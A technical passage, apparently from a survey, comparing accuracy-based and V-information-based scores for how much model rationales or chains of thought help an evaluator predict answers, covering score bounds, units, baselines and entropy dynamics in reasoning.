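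Even where the two scores rank rationales in the same order, they can give gaps of very different sizes. GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's rationales are only about one question apart in RQ but 0.089 nats apart in entropy gain, and people also rated GPT-4's higher. In contrast, the vacuous rationales and GPT-4's are about 14 questions apart in RQ but almost equal in entropy gain.

### Choosing between them

Entropy gain is the natural choice when a researcher can train the evaluators and read their probabilities. It estimates conditional V-information directly and captures changes in probability that accuracy misses. This matters most when the questions are very easy or very hard for the evaluator, because few rationales then change its top choice. Entropy gain is also better for comparing individual rationales, although the scores need checking against human judgment.

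Accuracy gain suits evaluators that provide only an answer. Mayne and colleagues used five evaluators, some of which are available only through their developers' services, and the method needed just one prediction per model per case. With 7,000 pairs of questions, a single prediction barely changes accuracy, so the measure's coarseness matters much less than it does with 229.

A researcher who can't see a model's probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times, but these estimates work badly for the log score. A label with a probability of 0.01 has an 82% chance of never appearing in 20 answers. Its estimated probability is then zero, which makes the loss infinite if that label is correct. Repeated sampling also requires many more predictions. Mayne and colleagues needed 70,000 predictions for each explained model, including those with and without explanations, and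 20 answers to each prompt would raise this to 1.4 million.

Human evaluators, such as those in Hong and Roth's study, also usually choose an answer instead of stating a probability. Their answers are expensive to collect, so samples tend to be small. Hase and colleagues judged 600 examples themselves, which took 1,800 responses because each example needed a prediction from the input, one from the explanation and one from both. A study could ask people for probabilities, but a single answer of 0% for the correct label would make the average log loss infinite, so the Brier score would be safer.

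The purpose of the rationale also matters. Accuracy gain measures what readers care about if they will act on the most likely answer and every mistake is equally bad. But a doctor may need to order another test when the probability of a disease is only 10%, which makes sense if missing the disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A rationale that correctly raises the probability from 5% to 30% could change the doctor's decision, but it would not affect accuracy because the most likely answer would still be that the patient doesn't have the disease.

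When both scores are available, reporting both takes almost no extra work. If their signs differ, the first step is to list the questions with the largest losses in log-probability and read their rationales. A few may be seriously misleading, a fault in the rationales that accuracy doesn't reveal. If the rationales look sound, the evaluator is probably overconfident, and the entropy gain should rise after temperature scaling.

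## The range and scale of each score

*RORA* gives the usual ranges, which are −1 to 1 for scores based on accuracy, such as RQ and LAS, and minus infinity to infinity for scores based on V-entropy, such as REV and RORA. These ranges are correct but too wide to show whether a score of 0.3 is high. On any particular dataset, each score has a lower maximum, which depends on how well the evaluator predicts the label without the rationale.

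### Limits of the defined quantity

Conditional V-information is never negative, because of optional ignorance. Its upper limit follows from the fact that no probability exceeds 1. The log loss on a discrete label therefore can't be negative, so H_V(Y|X,R) is at least zero and

0 ≤ I_V(R→Y|X) ≤ H_V(Y|X)

Suppose there are k possible labels, and V contains a predictor that always gives each a probability of 1/k. That predictor's loss is log k, so H_V(Y|X) and the gain are both at most log k. This upper limit is 1 bit for two labels and 2.32 bits for five.

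The gain can be larger if V doesn't include the uniform predictor. For example, every member of V might always give one of two options a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the options are equally common and the question gives no clue, the best loss without a rationale is 1.737 bits. If the rationale always identifies the correct option and a member of V can use it to give that option 0.9, the loss falls to 0.152 bits. The gain is then 1.585 bits, compared with a maximum of 1 bit when V includes the uniform predictor. This rarely matters in practice because ordinary neural networks can output equal probabilities.

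### Limits of an estimate

The score for one example is the estimated gain, log g′ − log g, where g′ and g are the probabilities that the evaluators assign to the label with and without the rationale. The first term is at most zero, so the score is at most −log g, the baseline evaluator's loss on that example. The average score over a set of examples is therefore at most the baseline evaluator's mean loss. Neither the score nor its average has a lower bound, because g′ can be arbitrarily close to zero.

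A poor baseline evaluator raises this ceiling above log k. If it assigns the correct label a probability of 0.2 on every question of a two-option task, the estimated gain can reach 2.32 bits. An estimate above 1 bit on such a task is a sign that the baseline evaluator does worse than a coin toss, or that it assigns probability to answers outside the two options.

The same inequality bounds the probabilities behind a published pointwise score s, in nats. If s is positive, the baseline probability was at most e^(−s). If s is negative, the probability with the rationale was at most e^s. Among the ECQA examples of Chen and colleagues, the rationale defining a bark scored 2.11, so the baseline evaluator assigned "bark" a probability of at most 0.12. The rationale about desk drawers scored −4.75, so the evaluator that read it assigned "desk" a probability below 0.01.

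Pointwise scores have no lower bound, even when both evaluators are the best in V. In the earlier two-option example, one rationale in ten supports the wrong option and scores −2.32 bits. If the share is ε instead, the best predictor gives the supported option probability 1 − ε, and a misleading rationale scores log₂(2ε). If one in a thousand misleads, that score is −8.97 bits, but misleading rationales then lower the average by only 0.009 bits, compared with 0.23 bits when one in ten misleads. When an evaluator is overconfident, its large losses need not be rare.

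### Limits of an accuracy gain

On one example, the accuracy gain is −1, 0 or 1. For the average, let a be the accuracy without the rationale. Accuracy with the rationale lies between 0 and 1, so

−a ≤ accuracy gain ≤ 1 − a

The score cannot span the full range from −1 to 1 on a single dataset. If the evaluator answers 90% of the questions correctly without rationales, a perfect set of rationales would raise its accuracy by 10 points, while a thoroughly misleading set could lower it by 90.

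LAS averages the gains of two groups, so its limits depend on the baseline accuracy in each. With a₀ for the non-leaking group and a₁ for the leaking group,

−½(a₀ + a₁) ≤ LAS ≤ 1 − ½(a₀ + a₁)

For example, suppose 85% of the rationales leak, a₁ is 0.72 and a₀ is 0.50. The overall baseline accuracy is then 0.687, so the ordinary accuracy gain can be at most 0.313, but LAS can reach 0.39. The rationales determine which group each question belongs to, so two sets of rationales for the same questions can have different LAS ceilings. On ECQA, "The answer is ..." has a LAS of 0.506 and an RQ of 0.432 in *RORA*.

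A LAS score can look low because it is close to its ceiling. On e-SNLI, Hase and colleagues gave the simulator rationales that a joint model wrote for its own answers. The simulator was right 99.97% of the time, but LAS was only 4.34 points. LAS probably had little room to rise, unless the few errors made up a noticeable part of a very small non-leaking group. They warn that scores on e-SNLI and CoS-E are not directly comparable, because they depend on how hard the task is.

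| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional V-information | 0 | V-entropy given the question |
| Entropy gain, one example | None | Baseline evaluator's loss on that example |
| Entropy gain, estimated average | None | Baseline evaluator's mean loss |
| Accuracy gain, one example | −1 | 1 |
| Accuracy gain, average | −a | 1 − a |
| LAS | −½(a₀ + a₁) | 1 − ½(a₀ + a₁) |

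### The ceilings on StrategyQA

The control rationales in *RORA* show the ceilings. An evaluator that reads "The answer is True" should always be right, so its accuracy gain should be exactly 1 − a. RQ is 0.406 for this sentence, with or without the human-collected facts, which implies a baseline accuracy of 0.594, or 136 of the 229 questions. The entropy gain without the correction for leakage is 0.673 in both cases, which should be the baseline evaluator's mean loss.

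*RORA* doesn't state the base of its logarithms, but the two ceilings are consistent with natural logarithms. An evaluator that is right on 59.4% of the questions and always has a confidence of 0.594 has a mean loss of 0.675 nats, or 0.974 bits. The published 0.673 is within 0.002 of the value in nats.

The baseline evaluator never sees a rationale, so one training run serves for every kind of rationale on the dataset, and they all have the same ceiling. The percentages below are calculations from the published scores:

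| Rationale | RQ | Share of 0.406 | Entropy gain (nats) | Share of 0.673 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous rationale | 0.376 | 93% | 0.505 | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 0.316 | 78% | 0.501 | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.311 | 77% | 0.412 | 61% |
| Human-collected facts | 0.138 | 34% | 0.121 | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.121 | 30% | 0.155 | 23% |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.071 | 17% | 0.102 | 15% |

Dividing every score in a column by the same number keeps their order but shows how much room for improvement each rationale leaves. GPT-4's rationales remove about three quarters of both the errors and the log loss, whereas the human-collected facts remove a third of the errors and less than a fifth of the loss. After correcting for leakage, GPT-4's score of 0.283 is 42% of the ceiling and the facts' score of 0.115 is 17%.

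The entropy share is lower than the accuracy share in every row, partly because removing all the loss requires the evaluator to be certain of the correct option, while removing all the errors only requires it to rank that option first. With the facts, the evaluator's accuracy rises from 59.4% to 73.2%, which removes 34% of its errors. If it were perfectly calibrated and equally confident on every question within each condition, its loss would fall from 0.675 to 0.581 nats, a reduction of only 14%. An entropy share of 18% therefore doesn't mean that the facts improved the evaluator's probabilities less than its choices.

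### Gains as shares of the remaining uncertainty

Dividing an entropy gain by its ceiling gives

I_V(R→Y|X) / H_V(Y|X) = 1 − H_V(Y|X,R) / H_V(Y|X)

This score has the same form as McFadden's pseudo-R², which measures how well a model predicts categories. The pseudo-R² is 1 minus the ratio of the model's log-likelihood to that of a model with no inputs. For a rationale, the baseline is an evaluator that reads the question. Because researchers measure both losses on held-out examples, the score can be negative.

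The ordinary R² of linear regression comes from the same kind of division. In the special case with linear predictors that Xu and colleagues describe, R² is V-information divided by the variance of Y rather than by the V-entropy. Y is continuous in this case, and its V-entropy is the variance plus a constant 0.572 nats that no predictor in the family can remove. In general, the divisor is the baseline loss minus the lowest loss that any prediction could have. That lowest loss is zero only for discrete labels.

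Frey and Ethayarajh report an increase in V-information for Etsy listings as a share of the largest possible increase. Listings from before the release of ChatGPT had 0.645 bits of V-information about whether an AI agent would select the product. V-information about a balanced yes-or-no decision is at most 1 bit, so the largest possible increase was 0.355 bits. Later listings had 0.143 bits more, which is 40% of that maximum.

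The accuracy version, which is the share of errors removed, makes the evaluators of Mayne and colleagues look more alike. Qwen3-32B's average gain was 2.5 times that of Gemini 3 Flash, but Qwen3-32B also made more errors without explanations. The explanations removed 34% of its errors and 23% of Gemini 3 Flash's, a ratio of 1.5. Differences in room for improvement therefore explain only part of the gap between the evaluators.

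Shares also help with strong evaluators. In the earlier comparison of small, medium and large evaluators, the large one gained only 0.03 bits, but this is 67% of the 0.044 bits that were left. The medium one gained 1 bit, or 76%. But a small divisor magnifies errors. An error of 0.01 bits in the gain changes the large evaluator's share by 23 percentage points and the medium one's by less than one.

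Shares with different divisors can't be added together. In the chain-rule example, where the V-entropy falls from 2.32 to 1.40 and then to 0.60 bits, the question removes 40% of the original uncertainty and the rationale removes 57% of the rest, but together they remove 74%. For the shares to add up as the gains do in the chain rule, a researcher has to divide both gains by the original 2.32 bits, which gives the rationale a share of 34%.

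The scores also have no fixed lower limit. On StrategyQA, the lowest possible accuracy gain is −0.594, or −146% of the ceiling, and the entropy share can fall without limit. A score of −50% means the loss grew by half, not that the rationales are halfway to the worst possible.

### Why QuaRTz scores exceed the two-option limit

The human rationales in QuaRTz have an average REV of 1.392, although a choice between two options can carry at most 0.693 nats, or 1 bit, of information. Chen and colleagues don't state which unit they use, but the average exceeds the limit in both.

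The limit doesn't apply because REV's evaluators generate the label as text without being given the options. Any string of words is a possible answer, and REV can be at most the baseline evaluator's loss over all those strings.

If the score is in nats, the baseline evaluator's geometric mean probability for the correct label was at most e^(−1.392), or 0.249, about the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely phrases. For example, if the question is whether a city that produces more pollutants will have cleaner or dirtier air, the vacuous rationale is "A city that produces more pollutants will have dirtier air." Without seeing the question, the evaluator could take the label to be "dirtier", "more pollutants", "a city" or "air".

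An evaluator that knew the options would need no further help, because only "dirtier" appears in the sentence, so its baseline loss and REV would both be close to zero. The high QuaRTz scores therefore probably reflect, in large part, how well the rationale helps the evaluator find the label in the sentence. A badly overconfident evaluator could also push a score above the two-option limit, but only if its baseline were much worse than chance.

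Researchers can restore the limit by dividing the probability of each option's text by the total probability of all the options. Hase and colleagues do this when they train the model that writes a separate rationale for each option. If a model gives "dirtier" a probability of 0.20, "cleaner" 0.05 and all other strings 0.75, the division changes the first two to 0.80 and 0.20. The loss on "dirtier" falls from 1.609 to 0.223 nats.

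RORA makes this adjustment in its training penalty but not in its final score, which uses the raw probability of the label's text. The ECQA results suggest that omitting it slightly affects the ceiling, even though RORA's evaluators see the answer options. RQ implies a baseline accuracy of 56.8% on ECQA. A calibrated evaluator with that accuracy and only five possible answers has a loss of at most 1.28 nats. Human explanations with the answer added scored 1.33, so the baseline loss must have been at least 1.33 nats. If the baseline evaluators for RQ and RORA were about equally accurate, RORA's was slightly overconfident or gave some probability to strings other than the five answers.

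### Longer labels

When the label is a string, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A one-token label with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats. A three-token label with a probability of 0.5 for each token has a loss of 2.08 nats, so its maximum score is three times as high. This effect of length is strongest when the label is a long text, such as the rewritten thoughts in the study by Goel and colleagues. A gain of 2 nats could remove most of the uncertainty about a single word but only a small part of the uncertainty about a paragraph.

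Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't fully solve this. An evaluator may assign "stadium" a probability close to 1 after "baseball", so the second token adds almost no uncertainty but still lowers the average. The average also depends on how a model splits words into tokens. Dividing by the baseline loss, which is the largest possible gain, avoids both problems because the same tokens contribute to both quantities.

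Ethayarajh and colleagues leave open-ended text generation to future work because it has no explicit distribution over all possible outputs. They suggest limiting the outputs with beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations at each step. The maximum score would then depend on how many continuations the researcher keeps.

### Percentage points, bits and nats

Some papers report RQ and LAS in percentage points, and others report them as fractions. The human LAS of 14.73 on CoS-E is 0.1473 as a fraction. *RORA* reports a REV of 0.147 on StrategyQA for the sentence that only states the answer, but that value is in nats and does not correspond to an accuracy of 14.7%.

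Percentages are ambiguous too. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% can be described as a gain of 20 percentage points, 33% more correct answers, or 50% fewer errors.

Converting nats to bits multiplies every entropy gain by 1.443. GPT-4's gain on StrategyQA is 0.501 nats (0.723 bits) out of a maximum of 0.673 nats (0.971 bits), which is 74% in either unit.

A difference in units can't explain every discrepancy between papers. For human ECQA explanations, Chen and colleagues report a REV of 0.794 and *RORA* reports 0.284, a ratio of 2.8. For CoS-E, the scores are 0.242 and 0.128, a ratio of 1.9. A change of unit would have produced the same ratio for both datasets. Chen and colleagues' scores come from T5 Large and *RORA*'s from T5-Base, which probably explains much of the difference.

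Effects per bit are also easier to interpret alongside the size of the average increase. Among recent Etsy listings that an AI agent would select, Frey and Ethayarajh find that an additional bit of usable information is associated with 81.9% more reviews. But one bit is the maximum for a balanced yes-or-no decision, and the average increase is 0.143 bits. If each equal step in information multiplies reviews by the same factor, that increase is associated with about 9% more reviews. Controlling for the seller and the age of the listing lowers the effect per bit to 15.5%, and the estimate for the average increase to about 2%.

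### Clipping

Clipping limits a score by replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. *VIG* (2026) clips an information gain used as a training reward for models that reason about images. The gain is how much the entropy of the model's next-token prediction falls when the model has the image. Estimates can be negative, partly because the model was trained with images but has to predict without one for the comparison. Clipping the reward to between −1 and 1 keeps it stable.

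When the score is used for measurement, clipping can change the conclusion. In the earlier ten-question example, one confident mistake contributed −8.70 nats and made the average −0.53. Clipping each gain to the same range raises the average to +0.24. A researcher may want this so that single mistakes don't dominate, but the clipped average no longer estimates conditional V-information. The clipped average also depends on the unit, because a limit of 1 nat allows larger changes in probability than a limit of 1 bit. The upper limit also discards information. For example, a rise in the label's probability from 0.10 to 0.45 is a gain of 1.50 nats, which clipping reduces to 1.

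A better option is to mix a 1% share of uniform guessing into the probabilities before taking logarithms, which also satisfies the error bound of Xu and colleagues. On a two-option task, this keeps every probability at or above 0.005, so every gain lies between −5.30 and 5.30 nats. The average in the ten-question example becomes −0.14 nats, because the confident mistake still outweighs the other nine questions, though by much less. The result is still a difference between the log losses of two actual predictors.

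### Comparing scores across datasets

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that bits and nats allow standardised comparisons across datasets and models. An evaluator with a useless input can still predict the most common label, so its accuracy depends on how frequent that label is in the dataset. V-information is zero for a useless input on every dataset. This is a good argument against comparing raw accuracies, but the accuracy gain also subtracts a baseline, so it is zero for a useless input too.

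Their second piece of evidence is that BERT starts to make wrong predictions when the pointwise score falls to about 0.5 bits on SNLI, MultiNLI (a more varied version of SNLI) and CoLA, although CoLA has two labels and the others have three. Part of this agreement follows from arithmetic. With three equally common labels, the model always picks a label with a probability above 1/2 and never picks one below 1/3, so the threshold must lie between 0 and 0.58 bits. With five equally common labels, it could be anywhere up to 1.32 bits. With two labels, one of which covers 70% of examples, the threshold is −0.49 bits for the common label and 0.74 for the rare one.

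The score at which a rationale makes the label the model's top choice varies even within a dataset, because the label's baseline probability differs from question to question. On a two-option task, the threshold is 2.32 bits if the baseline probability is 0.10 and 0.15 bits if it is 0.45.

A score in bits always measures a reduction in log loss, but it doesn't show how much of the possible reduction was achieved. Hewitt and colleagues found that the first contextual layer of the language model ELMo adds 0.22 bits about a word's part of speech and 0.17 bits about whether a sentence is positive or negative. Sentiment has two labels, so its uncertainty is at most 1 bit, and the layer removes at least 17% of what the baseline left. Part of speech has 17 labels and up to 4.09 bits of uncertainty, so the same calculation gives a minimum of only 5%. The true share is probably much higher, because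 the word alone usually determines its part of speech and leaves little uncertainty to remove. The number of labels is therefore a poor substitute for the measured baseline loss.

Without the baseline losses, Chen and colleagues' REV scores also don't justify their conclusion that QuaRTz has better rationales than ECQA, CoS-E and e-SNLI.

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) lists the V-information of rationales for seven datasets and reports a correlation of 0.895 with the average length of the rationales. V-information ranges from −0.222 for SST2, a sentiment task, to 0.178 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other five values are within 0.005 of zero, so the correlation depends mostly on SST2 and GSM8K. These two datasets also have very different answers, which are positive or negative for SST2 and numbers for GSM8K.

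Scores are safer to compare when they have the same maximum. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses conditional V-information to compare how much several kinds of information about a person help predict that person's ratings. The baseline is always the item being rated, with no information about the person. All gains for the same set of ratings and the same predictive family therefore have the same maximum, and a gain of half as many bits is half as much of the possible improvement.

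Chen and colleagues and *RORA* don't compare the sizes of REV, LAS and RQ because the scales differ. Both rely mainly on rankings, and *RORA* also uses relative differences within each score. This is sensible when scores have different baselines or labels. But when one evaluator scores several kinds of rationale on the same questions, the sizes of the gaps are useful too, and rankings alone leave them out.

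Shares of the ceiling can also be used to compare results across datasets. Human explanations reach 98% of the RQ ceiling on ECQA, while the human-collected facts reach 34% on StrategyQA. Vacuous rationales reach 93% on both, so dividing by the ceiling does not correct for leakage. Readers can calculate these shares if a paper reports the baseline evaluator's accuracy and mean loss beside each gain.

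## Gains from a model's own chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can score this text like any other rationale, but the evaluator is often the model that wrote it. That model may have had little training in answering without reasoning, so the baseline needs more care.

### Reasoning that supports wrong answers

Chen and colleagues applied REV to chains of thought from two large models of 2022, GPT-3 and LaMDA. REV measures what a rationale adds beyond a vacuous one. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its chains of thought had a mean REV score of 0.92. LaMDA answered 59% correctly, but its chains of thought had a mean score of 0.99. Within each model, the scores for right and wrong answers were similar, and most were positive.

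These scores use the model's own answer as the label, and most of the reasoning supported that answer. Suppose that on five-option questions, a chain of thought always raises the probability of the model's answer from 0.20 to 0.90 and lowers the probability of each other option to 0.025. The gain on the model's own answer is 1.50 nats, however often the model is right. The gain on the correct answer is 1.50 nats when the model is right and −2.08 when it is wrong, which averages 0.68 nats at 77% accuracy and 0.03 at 59%.

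Chen and colleagues suggest that their result partly explains why chain-of-thought prompting had barely improved accuracy on CommonsenseQA. The REV scores are weak evidence for this, because reasoning that greatly improved accuracy would also support the model's answers and score high. To find out whether reasoning helps a model answer correctly, a researcher has to score it against the correct answer.

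### The gain from each step

Researchers can divide the gain from a chain of thought among its steps, as with any rationale of several sentences. If x is the question, y* the correct answer and c₁, c₂, … the steps, then

gain of step k = log p(y* | x, c₁ … c_k) − log p(y* | x, c₁ … c_{k−1})

For example, if three pens cost £2, how much do twelve pens cost? With invented probabilities, the steps might score like this:

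| Text added | Probability of "£8" | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | |
| "Twelve pens make four groups of three." | 0.70 | 0.560 |
| "Each pen costs about £0.70." | 0.56 | −0.223 |
| "Four groups at £2 each cost £8." | 0.98 | 0.560 |

The second step is a distraction, because multiplying the rounded price by twelve gives £8.40. The three gains add up to 0.896 nats, which is the gain of the whole chain. The last step also states the answer, so part of its gain is leakage.

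Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, rewrite the gain using Bayes' theorem:

gain of step k = log [p(c_k | x, c₁ … c_{k−1}, y*) / p(c_k | x, c₁ … c_{k−1})]

In this form, a step has a positive gain if the model would have been more likely to write it when given the answer. Liu and colleagues use this ratio to choose each token as the model writes. On problems from the 2024 AIME, their method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 40.8% to 56.7%. But the correct answer isn't available while a model is solving a problem, so they used a prompt that says the answer has been provided but leaves its place empty. The improvement is therefore evidence for this way of generating text, but only indirect evidence for the stepwise gain on the correct answer.

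*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) instead tracks the perplexity of the correct answer, which is the exponential of its average negative log-probability per token, and averages the changes over all the steps. Unlike a sum, this average depends on how finely the researcher divides the text into steps.

Researchers can also measure how each step affects the chance of reaching the model's own final answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) generates 50 continuations after each step and counts how many reach the correct answer and how many reach the model's original answer. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, several kinds of step affected the outcome, but steps that stated the final answer did so most often.

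### Certainty without correctness

When the correct answer isn't known, researchers can still measure how much a step reduces the model's uncertainty. If A is the model's answer, the reduction is

fall in entropy = H(A | x, c₁ … c_{k−1}) − H(A | x, c₁ … c_k)

This quantity looks much like the stepwise gain, but it treats confidence in a wrong answer and confidence in the right one alike.

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, give a simple counterexample. A question has two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.5. Its next step is equally likely to raise this to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1:

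| Next step | Probability of the correct answer | Fall in entropy (nats) | Gain on the correct answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to the correct answer | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.588 |
| Points to the wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.368 | −1.609 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.368 | −0.511 |

Suppose a model choosing between two answers gives the correct one a probability of 0.5, and its chain of thought is equally likely to raise that to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. The model becomes more certain either way, yet the expected gain on the correct answer is −0.51 nats. The average probability of that answer is still 0.5, but the log score falls more when the probability drops to 0.1 than it rises when the probability reaches 0.9.

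The two measures differ because the model becomes miscalibrated. After the step it is always 90% confident but right only half the time. If its probabilities were calibrated before and after the step, its average entropy would equal its average log loss at both points, so the average fall in entropy would equal the average gain.

Liu and colleagues prove a more general result. If a model's probabilities obey Bayes' theorem, the expected gain from sampling the next token is zero or less for any fixed answer. This is because the answer's probability before the token is sampled must equal the average of its possible probabilities afterward (the martingale property), and the average of the logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the martingale property to test whether models update their beliefs rationally.

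Reasoning often helps, although the result, taken literally, would mean that it never does on average. It can help because a model's immediate answers don't have to satisfy the condition. For example, a model may give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 when it answers immediately, but 0.9 after almost any chain of thought it writes, because writing lets it carry out calculations it can't do in a single step.

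The condition does hold if researchers define the probability at each point as the share of the model's possible continuations that end in that answer. The share before a step is then the average over the steps that could follow. With this definition, a positive gain means the chain is going better than the model's other possible chains from the same point. It doesn't measure how much reasoning helps compared with answering immediately.

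### When the two measures agree

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues propose a condition under which falling uncertainty indicates progress. Their Stepwise Informativeness Assumption is that, among steps that reduce the model's entropy, the average gain on the correct answer is positive:

E[gain of step k | entropy falls at step k] > 0

Individual steps can still lower the probability of the correct answer, and the average gain over all steps can be negative even if the assumption holds. Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one has a probability of 0.8. The next step raises that probability to 0.9 three times out of four and lowers it to 0.5 otherwise. Entropy falls only when the probability rises to 0.9, which is a gain of 0.118 nats, but the average gain over all steps is −0.029 nats.

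Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 16 open-weight models. They sampled one chain of thought per question, stopped it at regular points, and generated 16 continuations from each point to estimate the probabilities of the answers. For each chain, they then correlated the entropy with the negative log-probability of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that the model tended to give the correct answer more probability as it became more certain. These are some of the averages:

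| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition algebra) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | −0.297 | −0.617 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.641 | 0.509 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.315 | −0.393 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.755 | 0.487 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.783 | 0.288 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.867 | 0.726 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.795 | −0.775 |

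In all six models studied in both base and instruction-tuned versions, the tuned version had the higher correlation on both datasets. Fine-tuning the base version of Gemma 2 2B on correct worked solutions to GSM8K problems changed the correlation from negative to positive, which is more direct evidence that training causes the difference.

These results support the assumption for models that can usually solve the problems, but they don't test it directly, as the paper acknowledges. The correlation compares levels of entropy and log-probability along a chain, while the assumption concerns the average gain from steps that lower entropy. The strongly negative result for the DeepSeek model may also be partly an artefact. The experiment stopped generation at 600 tokens and treated every unreadable output as the same "null" answer, so a model that writes long solutions could show low entropy just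 because most of its continuations were cut off.

A fall in entropy is a useful but fallible signal. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked models for an answer after each step and found that entropy usually dropped suddenly. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy was below 20% before the drop and above 60% after it. If it was only slightly above 60%, more than a third of the confident answers were still wrong. On easy problems, the drop came about a third of the way through the reasoning, so models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

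A model's own text can also make it more confident without any new evidence. Welch and colleagues had a model repeatedly reason about a question and answer it, with all the earlier text kept in its context. After the first round, the log-probability of its answer rose almost to zero, meaning the model was nearly certain.

### Entropy in solutions to mathematics problems

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* compares entropy along correct and incorrect chains of thought. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B solved almost 5,000 competition problems from seven areas of mathematics. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read each solution step by step. After each step, it received the correct answer one token at a time, and the study averaged the entropy of its predictions for those tokens. Because solutions differ in length, the study stretched or compressed their entropy curves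 to a common length before averaging them.

Entropy fell steadily in correct solutions, and faster than in incorrect ones. In harder areas, where Qwen2.5-32B solved as few as 63% of the problems, the entropy of incorrect solutions stayed flat or even rose. In easier areas, where it solved up to 95%, the entropy of incorrect solutions sometimes fell but stayed above that of correct ones. Incorrect solutions were also longer. Human solutions reduced entropy sharply in the first few steps and then levelled off.

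The study suggests discarding solutions whose entropy doesn't fall. The evidence for this is limited because the correct and incorrect solutions are mostly answers to different problems. Hard problems could cause both high entropy and wrong answers, even if entropy were unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. Comparing several solutions to the same problem would control for difficulty. The measurement also needs the correct answer, since the evaluator reads its tokens, and the paper notes that users won't have it in practice.

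An appendix reports the same comparison using the negative log-probability of the correct answer, the quantity behind the stepwise gain. It tended to level off as the reasoning continued, and it didn't consistently separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. The correct answer often had a higher probability after an incorrect solution than after a correct one. This is surprising, because a solution that supports a wrong answer should make the correct one less likely. Averaging over tokens may be part of the reason, since the later tokens of the correct answer may be easy to predict from the first few, regardless of the solution.

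### What counts as answering without reasoning

Any gain from reasoning is measured against how the model answers without it. Asking for only the final answer may not provide that baseline, because many models reason anyway. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* reports that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent such reasoning.

The study, published in November 2026, measured accuracy in three conditions. In the first, the prompt asked the model to reason step by step. In the second, the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer. In the third, the forced baseline, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

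When asked for the answer alone, the main group of 29 open-weight models wrote more than 16 tokens for 43% of questions on both GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", they wrote long answers a third of the time. On MATH-500, these long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for full chains of thought on the same questions. The baseline of asking for the answer alone therefore already included much of the benefit of reasoning.

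Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, was the most accurate of the 36 models in the study. On 398 MATH-500 questions, chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over the requested baseline and 16.0 points over the forced one. For the requested baseline, it gave long answers 79% of the time. If those answers benefited fully from reasoning and the short ones not at all, the gain over that baseline would be 21% of 16.0, or 3.4 points. This is close to the measured 2.7, so hidden reasoning in the long answers accounts for most of the difference between the two baselines.

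The choice of baseline also changes which models appear to benefit most. Across all pairs of models in the main group, switching baselines reversed the order of the two models' gains about a fifth of the time: 18% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks, 20% on GSM8K, and 21% on MATH-500. Different prompt wordings can't explain this, because the order still changed in about a fifth of GSM8K pairs after averaging over many prompts. On MATH-500, the common claim that larger models gain more held in seven of eight model series with the requested baseline, but in only four with the forced one.

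The forced baseline is closer to the baseline that conditional V-information uses, but a model trained to reason first may be far from the best predictor in its family when it has to answer immediately. Training it to answer directly could improve the baseline and shrink the 16-point gain. The study also found that starting a model's reply for it and cutting the reply short changes how some models answer.

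For a practical decision, the baseline should match how the model will actually run. The study considers a team that can use chain of thought for only a third of its models and asks the others for a direct answer. On MATH-500, choosing that third by gains over the forced baseline yielded 13.1 fewer points of accuracy per chosen model than choosing by gains over the requested baseline.

### Uncertainty about words and restated answers

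Some researchers measure the entropy of each token in the reasoning itself instead of the entropy of the answer. They use it to decide which tokens matter most in training, or which ones to delete to shorten the text. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, show that this entropy mixes three choices: whether to write a connecting or formatting token such as "so" or "wait", which one to write, and what content to write otherwise. If s is the total probability of the connecting and formatting tokens, then

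H = H(s) + s H(connective) + (1 − s) H(content)

H(s) is the entropy of the choice between connectives and content, where s is the probability of a connective. Suppose that at one point in the text s is 0.5, the model has ten equally likely connectives to choose from, and the content entropy is 0.08 nats. The total entropy is 1.88 nats. At a second point, s is 0.02, the choice of connective is certain, and the content entropy is 1.34 nats, for a total of 1.41 nats. The first point has the higher total, although the model is far more uncertain about content at the second.

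Papamichalis and Ruane examined the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. In models trained heavily on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, 26% to 41% of these tokens were in that group mainly because of the choice and use of connectives. In one model, however, the choice of connective provided 0.81 nats of information about the next content word, so ignoring connectives would discard some of the reasoning.

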